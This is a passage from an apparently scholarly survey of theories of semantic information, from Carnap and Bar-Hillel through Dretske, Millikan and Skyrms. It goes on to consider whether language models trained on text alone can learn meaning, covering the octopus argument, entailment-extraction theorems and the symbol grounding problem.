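Relabelling leaves these amounts of information unchanged, as it does Shannon's. One of the conditions on p is that exchanging a property for its opposite leaves every probability the same, so "the plant is safe" and "the plant is dangerous" carry 1 bit each. The two sentences rule out different worlds, but only because the words of the language come with an interpretation. The theory therefore measures how far a meaningful sentence narrows the possibilities, but does not explain how the sentence got its meaning. It also does not cover what a sender intends to convey, which Carnap and Bar-Hillel assigned to pragmatics, the study of language in use.

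The infinite value in the last row of the table became known as the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. Bar-Hillel and Carnap had anticipated the objection, replying that semantic information, as they meant it, does not imply truth, so a false sentence that says a lot is highly informative. A contradiction, they wrote, "is too informative to be true." The result follows from their initial requirement that a sentence's information include that of every sentence it implies. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so anyone who wants to give it a low score must restrict or drop the requirement.

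At the other end of the scale, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information, because it holds in every world, although many people would learn something from it. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this too. Their measures describe an ideal receiver who knows all of logic and mathematics, and they compared this fiction to the theory of ideal gases, which is useful even though no real gas is ideal. Xu and colleagues instead define usable information for receivers with limited computing power.

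### Truth

Luciano Floridi, in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004), took the paradox as a sign that the theory had gone wrong at its root, by allowing information to be false. In Floridi's view, false information is no more a kind of information than a false policeman is a kind of policeman. The alternative measure scores a sentence σ by its discrepancy θ from the actual situation:

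ι(σ) = 1 − θ(σ)²

An exact and complete truth has a discrepancy θ of zero. For a true but less specific sentence, θ is the share of possible situations in which it would be true. For a false description made up of several simple claims, θ is the negative of the share of those claims that are wrong. Tautologies have a θ of +1 and contradictions −1, so both have an informativeness ι of zero. The values below assume that A, B and C are all true.

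| Sentence | True? | θ | ι |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B and C | yes | 0 | 1 |
| A | yes | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A or B or C | yes | 0.875 | 0.23 |
| A and B and not C | no | −0.33 | 0.89 |
| Not A and not B and not C | no | −1 | 0 |
| A and not A | no | −1 | 0 |

The false sentence in the fourth row scores higher than the true one in the second. Floridi can accept this by separating informativeness from information. *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the distinction with the example of a caterer. If 200 guests will come, "201 guests" is false but helps the caterer more than "between 100 and 200", which is true. The fifth row is harder to defend, because a consistent sentence that gets everything wrong scores the same as a contradiction. Floridi's own conditions reserve −1 for contradictions, and a reader who knew that every claim in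 the sentence was wrong could reverse them all and learn the whole truth.

That case resembles the rewired alarm, which misleads only people who do not know about the rewiring. Once "on" means "dangerous", only someone who knows the state of the plant can use truth, like accuracy, to distinguish the two alarms. Floridi's measure assumes "localised omniscience", meaning complete information about the situation.

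Philosophers still disagree about whether information has to be true. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Fred Dretske (1983) agrees with Floridi that it does, and compares misinformation to a decoy duck, which is not a duck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists opponents of this view, including Giuseppe Primiero, who ties information to proof instead of truth. Others measure how close a statement comes to the truth, so a false statement that comes close can still carry information. Their measures also avoid the paradox, so the paradox alone is not a good reason to require truth. The remaining dispute is partly about how to use the word "information", and Shannon doubted that one concept of information would serve every purpose.

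Neither side of the dispute explains how a string of symbols acquires a meaning that could be true or false. Floridi (2005), in *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?*, defines semantic information as data that are well formed, meaningful and truthful. Egyptian hieroglyphs satisfied this definition even when nobody could read them. But Floridi calls the question of how data acquire a meaning "one of the hardest problems in semantics" and sets it aside.

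### Lawful dependence

Dretske tackled that question in a book of 1981, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. The aim was an account of information that needs no interpreter, because interpreters are among the things it should help to explain. Tracks in the snow carry information about animals whether or not anyone can read them. By Dretske's definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F exactly when

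P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. Background knowledge can add to what a signal carries. The news that a chess knight is not on one square tells a player where it is if the player knows that only one other square was available.

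Dretske also requires the probabilities to come from a law, not from coincidence. Suppose every sphere in some collection happens to be plastic. A signal can depend on an object being a sphere without depending on it being plastic, even though a list of cases would show the two properties together every time. Dretske therefore adds to statistics a lawful dependence that covers what would happen as well as what has happened.

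Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly one. First, with any lower threshold, say 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each at 0.91, but not the information that s is both. Second, information could be lost in copying even if every link passed it on. If C makes B 91 per cent likely and B makes A 91 per cent likely, C may make A only 83 per cent likely. Third, knowledge seems to require certainty. Someone who draws a ball from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know, before looking, that it is red.

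By this standard, the alarm that matches the plant's state in 90 per cent of cases never carries the information that the plant is dangerous. Patrick Suppes, in the commentary *Probability and information*, objected that all real measurement is imperfect in this way. Even a Geiger counter misses some particles and registers others that are not there, but it would be absurd to say it conveys no information. Suppes also thought that information should decay in copying, as it does when people pass on news. Dretske replied that we calculate probabilities against background conditions that we treat as fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could suddenly turn soft, but engineers ignore this when they call the instrument reliable. Dretske admitted that the choice of what to ignore is partly pragmatic. Some ordinary instruments can then meet the standard, but what their signals carry depends on that choice.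 Counters whose known error rate is part of their normal operation still fail it.

A larger difficulty is explaining how beliefs can be false when information in this sense cannot. Dretske argued that a belief gets its content during learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects mistakes, until some structure in the child's brain responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same structure has responded to the wrong thing. It still means "bird", because that is the information it developed to carry, so the child has a false belief.

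Dretske had to explain why training produces one concept and not another that fits the same samples. For example, every sample of water that a child meets also contains oxygen atoms, yet the child learns "water" and not "contains oxygen". His answer was to test the child on rust or air, which contain oxygen but do not prompt the response. But the same test seems to give the wrong result when a child taught "bird" also responds to aeroplanes. It suggests that the child's concept was "bird or aeroplane" all along, and that the child made no mistake.

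This is a case of what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* recounts his two objections to the appeal to learning. First, there is no principled point at which learning ends and use begins. Second, suppose a pupil who has learned to recognise dogs mistakes a fox for one just after the last lesson. The fox would have caused the same response just before that lesson, so the lessons fit "dog or fox" as well as "dog". Appealing to the teacher's intention that the pupil learn "dog" would explain one meaning by another, and Dretske had set out to explain meaning without presupposing any.

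Fodor proposed that foxes trigger the dog state only because dogs do, whereas dogs would trigger it even if foxes did not. On his account, the state means "dog" because the dependence runs one way. Critics answer that an electrode in the brain could trigger the state even if dogs did not. They also say it is hard to see why the fox response should depend on the dog response unless the state already meant "dog".

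### A function and a user

In later work Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. An item can have a function it fails to perform. For example, a pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), most theories of this type identify an item's function with the effect that led selection to favour it or earlier items of its kind. Since selection is a causal process, such functions do not depend on anyone's intentions.

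Ruth Millikan added a consumer, the system that uses a signal produced by another system. What the signal means depends on this consumer. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run into the trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call is true in the circumstances where the response it prompts would help the monkeys survive. Running into a tree helps against leopards, so the first call means there is a leopard.

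On this account, a signal can be wrong most of the time. Millikan observed that very few sperm fertilise an egg, although that is their function. Even if nine in ten leopard calls were false, the calls would still be about leopards if the tenth saved enough monkeys to keep the practice going. Under Dretske's definition, such calls would carry no information that a leopard is near. The account also distinguishes the two alarms in the plant. If operators have learned to run when the alarm is on because doing so has saved them, "on" means danger, and the rewired alarm misleads them.

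The main objection is that selection may not settle exactly what a signal is about. Suppose that rabbits evolve neurons that fire at the sight of dogs and make the rabbits freeze. The neurons fire just as readily at anything that looks like a dog, so perhaps their function is to detect dog look-alikes. Millikan and others reply that freezing helped because it protected rabbits from dogs, not from look-alikes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the signal might then just as well mean "predator", because the dogs mattered as predators. The ancestral rabbits would have survived equally well whether the neurons' function was to detect dogs, dog look-alikes or predators.

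Fodor also doubted that natural selection could shape a separate state for each thing we think about, since our ancestors did not evolve among skyscrapers or film stars. Defenders answer that functions may also come from learning and conditioning. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, argues that a new item can derive a function from the functions of the device that produced it.

If learning can confer functions, training might do so too. Training adjusts a neural network's weights to lower the loss, so a state inside the network can persist because of its effects, much as a selected trait does. In their 2023 paper *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that some language models, particularly those fine-tuned on human feedback, have the right kind of history for their internal states to be about the world. The rabbit's problem applies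 here too. If raters reward the answers they believe, then wherever they are right, a state that tracks the facts gets the same reward as one that tracks the raters' opinions. The history of rewards therefore does not determine whether the state's function is to track the facts or the opinions. One could appeal to the designers' intentions, as we do to say what a computer's trackpad is for, but a state would then have its intended function even if training had made it do something else.

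### Signalling games

Selection and use also appear in signalling games, a simpler setting that allows exact calculation. David Lewis introduced these games in 1969 to show how a convention can exist without an earlier language in which to agree on it. Brian Skyrms used them in his 2010 book *Signals* to connect meaning with information theory. In the smallest interesting game, the state is 1 or 2 with equal probability. A sender sees the state and shows a red or blue signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both players gain one point if the act's number matches the state's, and nothing otherwise.

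Two conventions succeed every time. In one, red goes with state 1 and act 1, and blue with state 2 and act 2. The other swaps the colors. If the sender follows one convention and the receiver follows the other, they fail every time. Players who ignore the signals succeed half the time.

The players can reach a convention without understanding the game. In one model, the sender has an urn for each state, containing a red ball and a blue ball, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn to choose a signal or act, then puts it back. After each success, both add another ball of the kind they drew. If the first round succeeds with state 1, red and act 1, the chance that the sender will show red in state 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as does the chance that the receiver will answer red with act 1. Skyrms and three co-authors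 proved in 2009 that this process settles on one of the two conventions with probability one. Early luck strongly influences which one.

Skyrms defines the informational content of a signal as a list with one entry for each state:

log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)]

When red goes with state 1, it raises the probability of state 1 from 1/2 to 1, an entry of +1 bit, and lowers the probability of state 2 to zero, an entry of −∞. Under the other convention, red's two entries are swapped. The mutual information between states and signals is 1 bit under both conventions, so it does not identify which one the history of play produced.

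Informational content depends only on statistics, so frequent mistakes change what a signal means instead of counting as mistakes. In their 2018 paper *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Nicholas Shea, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao proposed a refinement called functional content, which depends on how much each state helps to explain why senders and receivers keep using a signal once its use has settled. For example, some birds might call whenever they see a hawk, which is 2 per cent of the time, or a harmless shadow, which is 8 per cent. A call then raises the probability of a hawk from 2 to 20 per cent and that of a shadow from 8 to 80 per cent. Both rise tenfold, so hawks and shadows have the same entry in the call's informational content, +3.32 bits. But hiding helps the birds only when there is a hawk, and that benefit explains why they keep using the call. Its functional content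 is therefore "hawk", and a call at a shadow is false. Working out functional content requires knowing the benefits of each response as well as the probabilities.

### Survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object that if a scientist assigns a system's goal, such as winning points in a game, information defined by that goal has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. They also reject defining meaning by functions that come from past selection, because this would exclude a newly synthesised organism and make meaning depend on history instead of on what a system does now. They instead define meaning in terms of the system's continued existence.

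Their test works as follows. Take a system and its environment with some joint distribution of states, and let them interact for a time τ. Measure the system's viability at the end. Then start again with the correlations between system and environment scrambled, and compare:

value of information = viability with correlations − viability without them

Moving rocks between fields doesn't change how many turn to dust within a year. Moving a hurricane to another patch of warm ocean makes little difference to its strength an hour later. But a bird that has hidden food may starve if it is moved to a different forest, so the information in its memory has a high value. The value can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better without the information.

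Scrambling only some of the correlations reveals which ones matter. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of ordinary information that preserves the system's full viability. Suppose a bird remembers which of eight trees holds its food and which of four clearings has the most flowers. If all combinations are equally likely, its memory carries 3 + 2 = 5 bits. Scrambling the part about flowers doesn't affect survival, but scrambling any of the part about trees makes some birds starve. The bird has 3 bits of semantic information and a semantic efficiency of 3/5.

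This procedure doesn't require an interpreter, and it uses interventions, which show what the information does and not merely what it accompanies. Its weak point is viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest measuring viability by the negative of the system's entropy, because a system whose states are widely scattered is unlikely to be in any of the few states in which it counts as existing. But low entropy doesn't imply that the system still exists. Entropy depends on how probable the states are, not on which states they are, so a population of birds that had all frozen to death in the same posture could score as well as a living one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow other measures of viability, but then someone must decide which states count as continued existence. A researcher also chooses where the system ends and over what period to follow it, although Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss ways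 to automate these choices. Many meaningful thoughts, such as an astronomer's belief about a distant galaxy, may also make no difference to anyone's survival.

### A semantics already in Shannon's theory

Alistair Isaac denies that content needs any of these additions. In a 2019 paper, *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, Isaac argues that the standard theory already contains an adequate notion of content, namely the changes a signal makes to the log-probabilities of the possible states. These are the entries in Skyrms's list, but Isaac does not need a game to define them. The paper traces the idea to Alan Turing, who secretly developed an equivalent theory while breaking codes at Bletchley Park.

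The plant's alarms illustrate Isaac's idea. When the original alarm is on, the probability of danger rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which gives an entry of +0.85 bits, and the probability of safety falls to 0.1, which gives an entry of −2.32 bits. When the rewired alarm is on, the two entries are swapped. For both alarms, the average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or 0.531 bits, which is the mutual information. So Shannon's quantities distinguish the alarms before averaging, but not after. Dretske had made the related point that one can average how much information several messages carry but not their contents, such as the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married.

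Isaac is right that the theory contains more than total amounts. However, the list has an entry for danger only because someone has described the plant's states as safe and dangerous. A reader who saw only the numbers +0.85 and −2.32 could not tell which concerned danger. An objective that maximises mutual information uses only the average of such numbers. Isaac also offers the account as a theory of natural meaning, the sense in which spots mean measles, so it leaves much of what Grice called nonnatural meaning unexplained.

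### Comparing the ingredients

The accounts above do not fit well with the common view that Shannon information is quantitative, objective and independent of minds, while semantic information is qualitative, subjective and dependent on them. Carnap and Bar-Hillel measure meaning numerically, Dretske's information exists without minds, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert's applies to rocks. In *The Relation Between Shannon Information and Semantic Information*, Weststeijn (2022) asks whether this contrast holds up. The accounts differ more in what they need besides probabilities than in where they fall on either side of the contrast.

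| Ingredient | Account | How error arises | What probabilities do not supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | Carnap and Bar-Hillel | A sentence rules out the actual world | An interpreted language, and weights for its worlds |
| Truth | Floridi | False content does not count as information | An interpreted language, and the actual situation |
| Law | Dretske | A state responds to something other than what it developed to indicate | Laws, a learning period, and conditions to hold fixed |
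| Function | Millikan | A signal occurs without the circumstances that made its use succeed | A history of selection, and a way to describe what it favoured |
| Use | Skyrms; Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao | A signal points to a state that does not obtain | States, acts and pay-offs |
| Survival | Kolchinsky and Wolpert | Information makes the system less viable | A boundary, a timescale and a standard of viability |

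Accounts based on worlds and truth are useful for measuring what a sentence conveys once it has a meaning, but they cannot explain how the alarm's "on" came to stand for danger. Accounts based on law, function, use and survival try to explain this, and those that involve a user handle the rewired alarm best. If operators run when the alarm is on and stay when it is off, rewiring it makes them run at the wrong times, whatever the two settings are called. An account based on law alone handles the case less well, because a perfectly reliable alarm depends on the state of the plant just as lawfully after rewiring as before.

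Dretske, Millikan, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave intentions out of the basic ingredients of their accounts because they want to explain meaning without presupposing it. These accounts might therefore show that a system's states have a meaning, but that meaning depends on which laws, rewards and dangers the system has encountered, and it may differ from the one a designer intended. In Fodor's example, the teacher wants the pupil to learn "dog", but everything in the lessons fits "dog or fox" equally well.

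## How much meaning can be recovered from text alone, in theory

Unlike Fodor's pupil, who sees some dogs, a language model trained only on text must learn whatever it learns about meaning from which words and sentences occur together. The distributional hypothesis holds that such patterns carry information about meaning. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces the debate about this hypothesis back at least to Zellig Harris, who argued in 1954 that patterns of sentences could serve as data for a theory of meaning. Someone who has just written "I have two cats" is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or with "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is much more likely. A model that predicts such text well may therefore need to register which sentences contradict or imply which others.

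### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey. Those intents are about something outside language.

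Bender and Koller's best-known argument is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot build one because it does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it gets by with replying "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

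The argument has three premises:

1. The training data contain only form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to learn that relation.

If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows. The claim about training data holds for a model trained only to predict text, but not for one also trained on human labels or captioned photographs, and Bender and Koller exempt such systems. The definition of meaning is a reasonable choice, although some philosophers reject it. Most of the dispute is about the premise that form contains too little information, which is nearly the same as the conclusion.

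Relabelling gives some support to Bender and Koller's octopus argument, since next-token loss does not determine what words such as "hot" and "cold" stand for. But people choose their words because of what they mean, so their intents leave traces in the text. Bender and Koller describe the messages on the cable as a projection of A's and B's intents. How much one can infer about those intents depends on how many different intents could have produced the same messages, and the thought experiment cannot settle that.

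The bear example is weaker evidence than it seems. Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, although this doesn't prove that text alone is enough, since their training includes human ratings and often pictures. Still, people have written a great deal about bears and sticks, and nothing in the story shows that a text predictor could not combine this information into useful advice. Bender and Koller reply that people constantly form new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and answers. This assumes that memorising is the only alternative to understanding, but predictors also generalise.

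The catapult example makes a better case because the octopus, if shown a coconut and a rope, could not tell which word named which object. The story involves two abilities, answering well in words and picking out objects, and only the second clearly requires a connection to something outside the text. Bender and Koller seem prepared to separate them. They note that if models trained on unpaired texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that one could instead infer that accurate translation does not require understanding. If someone draws the same inference about every verbal skill, the conclusion can't be refuted, but it also predicts very little about what such models can do.

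Another of Bender and Koller's examples led to theorems. They say that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, could not run a program if asked, because code does not include information about how to execute it. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

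### What assertions can reveal

A typical test in the programming language Python sets x to 3 and then asserts that x equals 3. Programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to hold, so a large corpus of code contains many hints about which expressions are equal. In 2021, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how far such hints could take an ideal learner. They replaced the corpus with something more generous, an oracle that the learner can question about any two expressions e and e′ in any context κ, meaning the code before and after them:

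ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise

The learner may query the oracle finitely many times about each expression before producing a representation of it. A separate program, without access to the oracle, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions are equal in a given context. If it always succeeds, the two programs together emulate the language's meanings.

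Emulation is possible whenever each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur, as in simple arithmetic. In the proof, the emulator goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first. To represent "2 + 6", it asks the oracle whether each string equals "2 + 6" and records the position of the first match, "8". The search always ends because "2 + 6" would eventually match itself. "4 + 4" gets the same position as "2 + 6", while "2 + 7" gets a different one. Since values never depend on context, comparing positions correctly shows whether two expressions are equal wherever they occur.

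This method sorts expressions into groups with equal values but does not reveal what the values are. If each value were replaced one-for-one with a different object, the oracle would give the same answers and the learner would write down the same positions. Merrill and colleagues accept that if understanding means identifying what words refer to, a system without grounding cannot understand. They asked whether such a system could reproduce the relations between meanings.

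Even this can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues' counterexample is a family of small languages based on Python. Each language has a constant M with a hidden value m, either a whole number or infinity. Each program defines a function, leq(), that returns whether a number n is less than M, and n varies from program to program. If m is infinite, leq() equals True in every program. Suppose a learner asks whether leq() equals True for every n up to 1,000, and the answer is always yes. The answers would have been the same if m were 1,001, but then leq() would be false when n is 1,001. However many questions the learner asks, some finite m fits all the answers as well as infinity does. Therefore no single method can emulate every language in the family, although anyone who knew m, which Merrill and colleagues compare to a cryptographic key, could run all the programs easily.

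The proof is sound, but it holds the learner to the severe standard of never making a mistake for any n, however large. If n cannot exceed a million, about 20 questions are enough, since each answer can halve the range of possible values. A connection to the world would not obviously help. Someone who could run the programs and watch the output, but could not look up M, would see the same results up to n = 1,000 in both cases. The obstacle is that finite evidence cannot settle a claim about infinitely many cases, which is a problem for people too.

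Merrill and colleagues do not prove their result for natural language, but they sketch an English version of the counterexample. They think a similar result probably holds, because English has pronouns and other expressions whose reference shifts with context and with the state of the world. They also allow that text may contain useful signals besides assertions, and they leave open what happens if the learner may sometimes be wrong. So the theorem shows that assertions do not always determine meaning, but it does not rule out that a fallible learner could get most of it from text.

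### Reading entailment off probabilities

Real text provides frequencies instead of an oracle. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) ask whether entailment can be recovered from these frequencies. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible world where the first is true. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

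The analysis starts with very simple speakers, who pick at random from the sentences they believe. If x entails y, a speaker who believes x also believes y, and so is exactly as likely to say y after x as to repeat x. If x does not entail y, some speakers who say x do not believe y, so as a group they say y after x less often than they repeat x. Therefore, x entails y exactly when p(x, y) = p(x, x).

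Since people don't talk like this, Merrill and colleagues then define Gricean speakers, after Grice's later work on conversation. These speakers try to tell a listener a lot in few words:

p(z | w) ∝ exp(α I(z; w) − c(z)), where I(z; w) = log ℓ(w | z) − log ℓ(w)

Here z is a text, and w is the world as the speaker believes it to be. The listener gives w a probability of ℓ(w) before reading the text and ℓ(w | z) afterwards, so I(z; w) is how much the text shortens the listener's description of w. The cost c(z) could be the length of the text, and α sets how much the speaker cares about informing the listener. A sentence that follows from what the speaker has already said provides no information. With such speakers, if x entails y, then

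p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

- p(x, y) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y.
- p(x, end) is the probability that a text consists of x and then stops.
- p(y, y) is the probability that a text begins with y said twice.
- p(y, end) is the probability that a text consists of y alone.

The left side measures how readily speakers add y after x instead of stopping. Two things normally affect this: how much y would tell the listener and how much it costs to say. After y itself, saying y again tells the listener nothing, so the right side depends only on the cost. If x entails y, then y tells the listener nothing after x either, and the two sides are equal. Taking logarithms gives a score that is zero for entailment:

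score(x, y) = log p(x, y) − log p(x, end) − log p(y, y) + log p(y, end)

With made-up frequencies, the test looks like this:

| First sentence, x | Second sentence, y | p(x, y) / p(x, end) | p(y, y) / p(y, end) | Score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have two cats | I have a cat | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| I have a cat | I have two cats | 0.2 | 0.01 | 3.0 |

The score is zero when "I have two cats" is followed by "I have a cat", because the first sentence implies the second. In the reverse order, the second sentence adds information, so speakers say it after the first twenty times as often as they would say it twice in a row.

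The 2022 paper stated that equality holds only when x entails y. According to a later erratum, rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also score zero, so a zero is strong but not conclusive evidence of entailment.

The theorem answers part of Bender and Koller's challenge, because it describes how to recover a real semantic relation from probabilities. But that relation holds between sentences. If "hot" and "cold" were swapped throughout a corpus, the test would find the same entailments with the words swapped. The test also doesn't show which sentences are true, since w is only what a speaker believes. A corpus written by people who sincerely believe the Earth is flat could still show that "the Earth is flat" entails "something is flat".

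The test is also hard to use. Merrill and colleagues estimate that counting sentences in a corpus would work for four-word sentences given about 10 billion training sentences, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-3, but that ten-word sentences would require about 10 million times as many. A language model can estimate the probabilities of sentences that never occur in its corpus, but people so rarely say the same thing twice in a row that getting p(y, y) wrong barely affects its training loss. Entailed pairs did score much closer to zero on average than other pairs in a toy language with three possible worlds and seven utterances, using a corpus generated by simulated Gricean speakers.

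Merrill and colleagues also prove a more general result that does not assume Gricean speakers. An ideal model encodes any semantic relation between sentences if, for any two candidate meanings, some text is more probable under one than the other. The proof gives no method for extracting the relation, and there may not be a computable one. The condition also fails when two assignments of meaning would lead people to write exactly the same texts, as in relabelling.

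### The test on real models

In the 2024 paper, Merrill and colleagues applied the score to natural sentences, using existing language models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Four of their datasets, built by crowd workers, cover many kinds of entailment. They measured success as the probability that the score ranks a random entailed pair on the correct side of a random non-entailed pair. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

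The score detected entailment well above chance, and better than a comparison based only on sentence length. Models that predicted text better also did better on the test. Merrill and colleagues could follow one model's training step by step, and its performance on three of the datasets rose sharply together after about a billion tokens. So models do learn something about entailment from prediction alone.

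But the theory predicts that entailed pairs have lower scores, and on all the broad datasets they had higher ones. When Merrill and colleagues let a regression choose its own weights for the four log-probabilities, the weights broadly agreed with the test with its sign reversed. In narrower sets of artificial examples, sentences with "and" and "or" matched the theory's original prediction, while those with quantifiers such as "all" and "some" matched the reversed one.

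The likely reason is that people are more redundant than Gricean speakers. Merrill and colleagues searched six collections of text for sentences that follow from the five before them, using two automatic classifiers and then checking the results by hand. Such sentences made up 0.24 per cent of Wikipedia and 1.88 per cent of a collection of news stories, with the other sources in between. If a Gricean speaker could always replace a redundant sentence with an equally long one that conveys 10 nats of information (about 14 bits), they would choose the redundant one at most once in about 22,000 cases (e^−10), which Merrill and colleagues round to 1 in 100,000. Even 1 in 22,000 is about fifty times lower than the rate found in Wikipedia.

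About 44 per cent of the redundant sentences repeated something, as when a reviewer complains of finding a lemon in a beer and then adds that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions. Merrill and colleagues first suggested that the sign was reversed because speakers repeat themselves in case the listener misses something. They derived a version of the test that corrects for this, but its sign was reversed too. They also suggest that an explanation makes the conclusion after it easier to take in, so that the conclusion takes less effort to say. This could raise the scores of entailed pairs, but it does not yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. Systematic errors in the models' probabilities could also be responsible.

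The probabilities contain a signal about entailment, but its sign is the reverse of what the theory of Gricean speakers predicts, so someone who trusted the theory would have misread it. Merrill and colleagues found the right direction because crowd workers had already labelled which pairs were entailments. What one can recover from text therefore depends on an account of why people write what they do. Probabilities alone do not provide that account, but some training methods build one into the objective.

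### What low loss guarantees about longer passages

Next-token loss scores one token at a time, while grammar, arguments and proofs extend over many. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that, under certain conditions, small errors need not accumulate until the text stops making sense.

Cao and Vempala consider a checker that takes the start of a document and the next k tokens and outputs yes or no, for example to flag errors in arithmetic. Its advantage, α, is how much more often it flags the model's continuations than the real ones. They show that any such checker can improve the model if the probability of the continuations it flags is lowered and the rest are raised to compensate. This reduces the loss by at least α²/(4k) per token and makes the network only slightly larger. If a checker flags 15 per cent of a model's ten-token continuations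 and 5 per cent of the real ones, the loss can be reduced by at least 0.1²/40, or 0.00025 nats per token.

Suppose developers train a model to the lowest loss possible at its size, then do the same with a slightly larger one, and the loss barely falls. Then no small checker can tell the first model's output from real text, because adding such a checker to the network would have lowered the loss more. The developers can know this without searching for a checker. By the theorem, trying two model sizes is enough with a probability of at least 90 per cent, and the size required grows only polynomially with k and does not depend on the length of the document.

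The theorem rests on substantial assumptions. It covers recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward, but not the transformers behind most current language models. It also assumes that training finds the lowest loss for each size, which ordinary methods do not guarantee. Cao and Vempala leave open how much text the training requires. The resulting network may also need a running time that is exponential in k. For example, if each text states a large number and then its prime factors, a small checker can multiply the factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them, and the theorem does not provide one.

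Within these limits, the result suggests that next-token prediction can capture more than local patterns. If a small network can check whether a passage has some property, the model's passages have that property almost as often as those in the corpus. This includes factual accuracy, because the network can have a list of facts built in. But the model only matches the corpus's rate of true statements, even if that rate is low.

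The theorem also implies that an octopus that predicted perfectly would be indistinguishable from B in the kinds of conversation that A and B usually have. This guarantee is an average over openings drawn from those conversations, so it barely constrains how the octopus would respond to the first message ever sent about a bear. Bender and Koller's story depends on moving the octopus to such a situation, which its training data hardly covered.

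### The dispute over reference

All these theorems concern relations between expressions, or between a model's text and people's. None explains how a word could be about anything. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the question of how symbols handled by formal rules can be connected to things in the world the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary without knowing any Chinese, where each definition leads only to more Chinese characters.

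Coelho Mollo and Millière's vector grounding problem is the same difficulty for neural networks, which work with lists of numbers instead of classical symbols. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains that they distinguish several senses of grounding. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, sensorimotor grounding connects it to perception and action, and relational grounding connects it to other representations. Communicative grounding concerns shared understanding in conversation, and epistemic grounding concerns links to a body of knowledge. The octopus has extensive relational grounding but, at least for coconuts, no sensorimotor grounding. Philosophers disagree about whether it could still have referential grounding.

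Some deny that meaning needs reference. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept's meaning lies largely in its role among other concepts. People understand "prime number" and "justice" without having touched or seen either, and a text can teach how these terms relate to others. This view fits the entailment theorem well, since entailments are a large part of a concept's role.

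The weakness of this view is that words with the same inferential role can refer to different things. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is a different chemical. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences using the word "water" while talking about different liquids. A defender can consistently reply that the two words had the same meaning and differed only in reference, but a designer who wants a system to monitor the water supply needs the reference as well.

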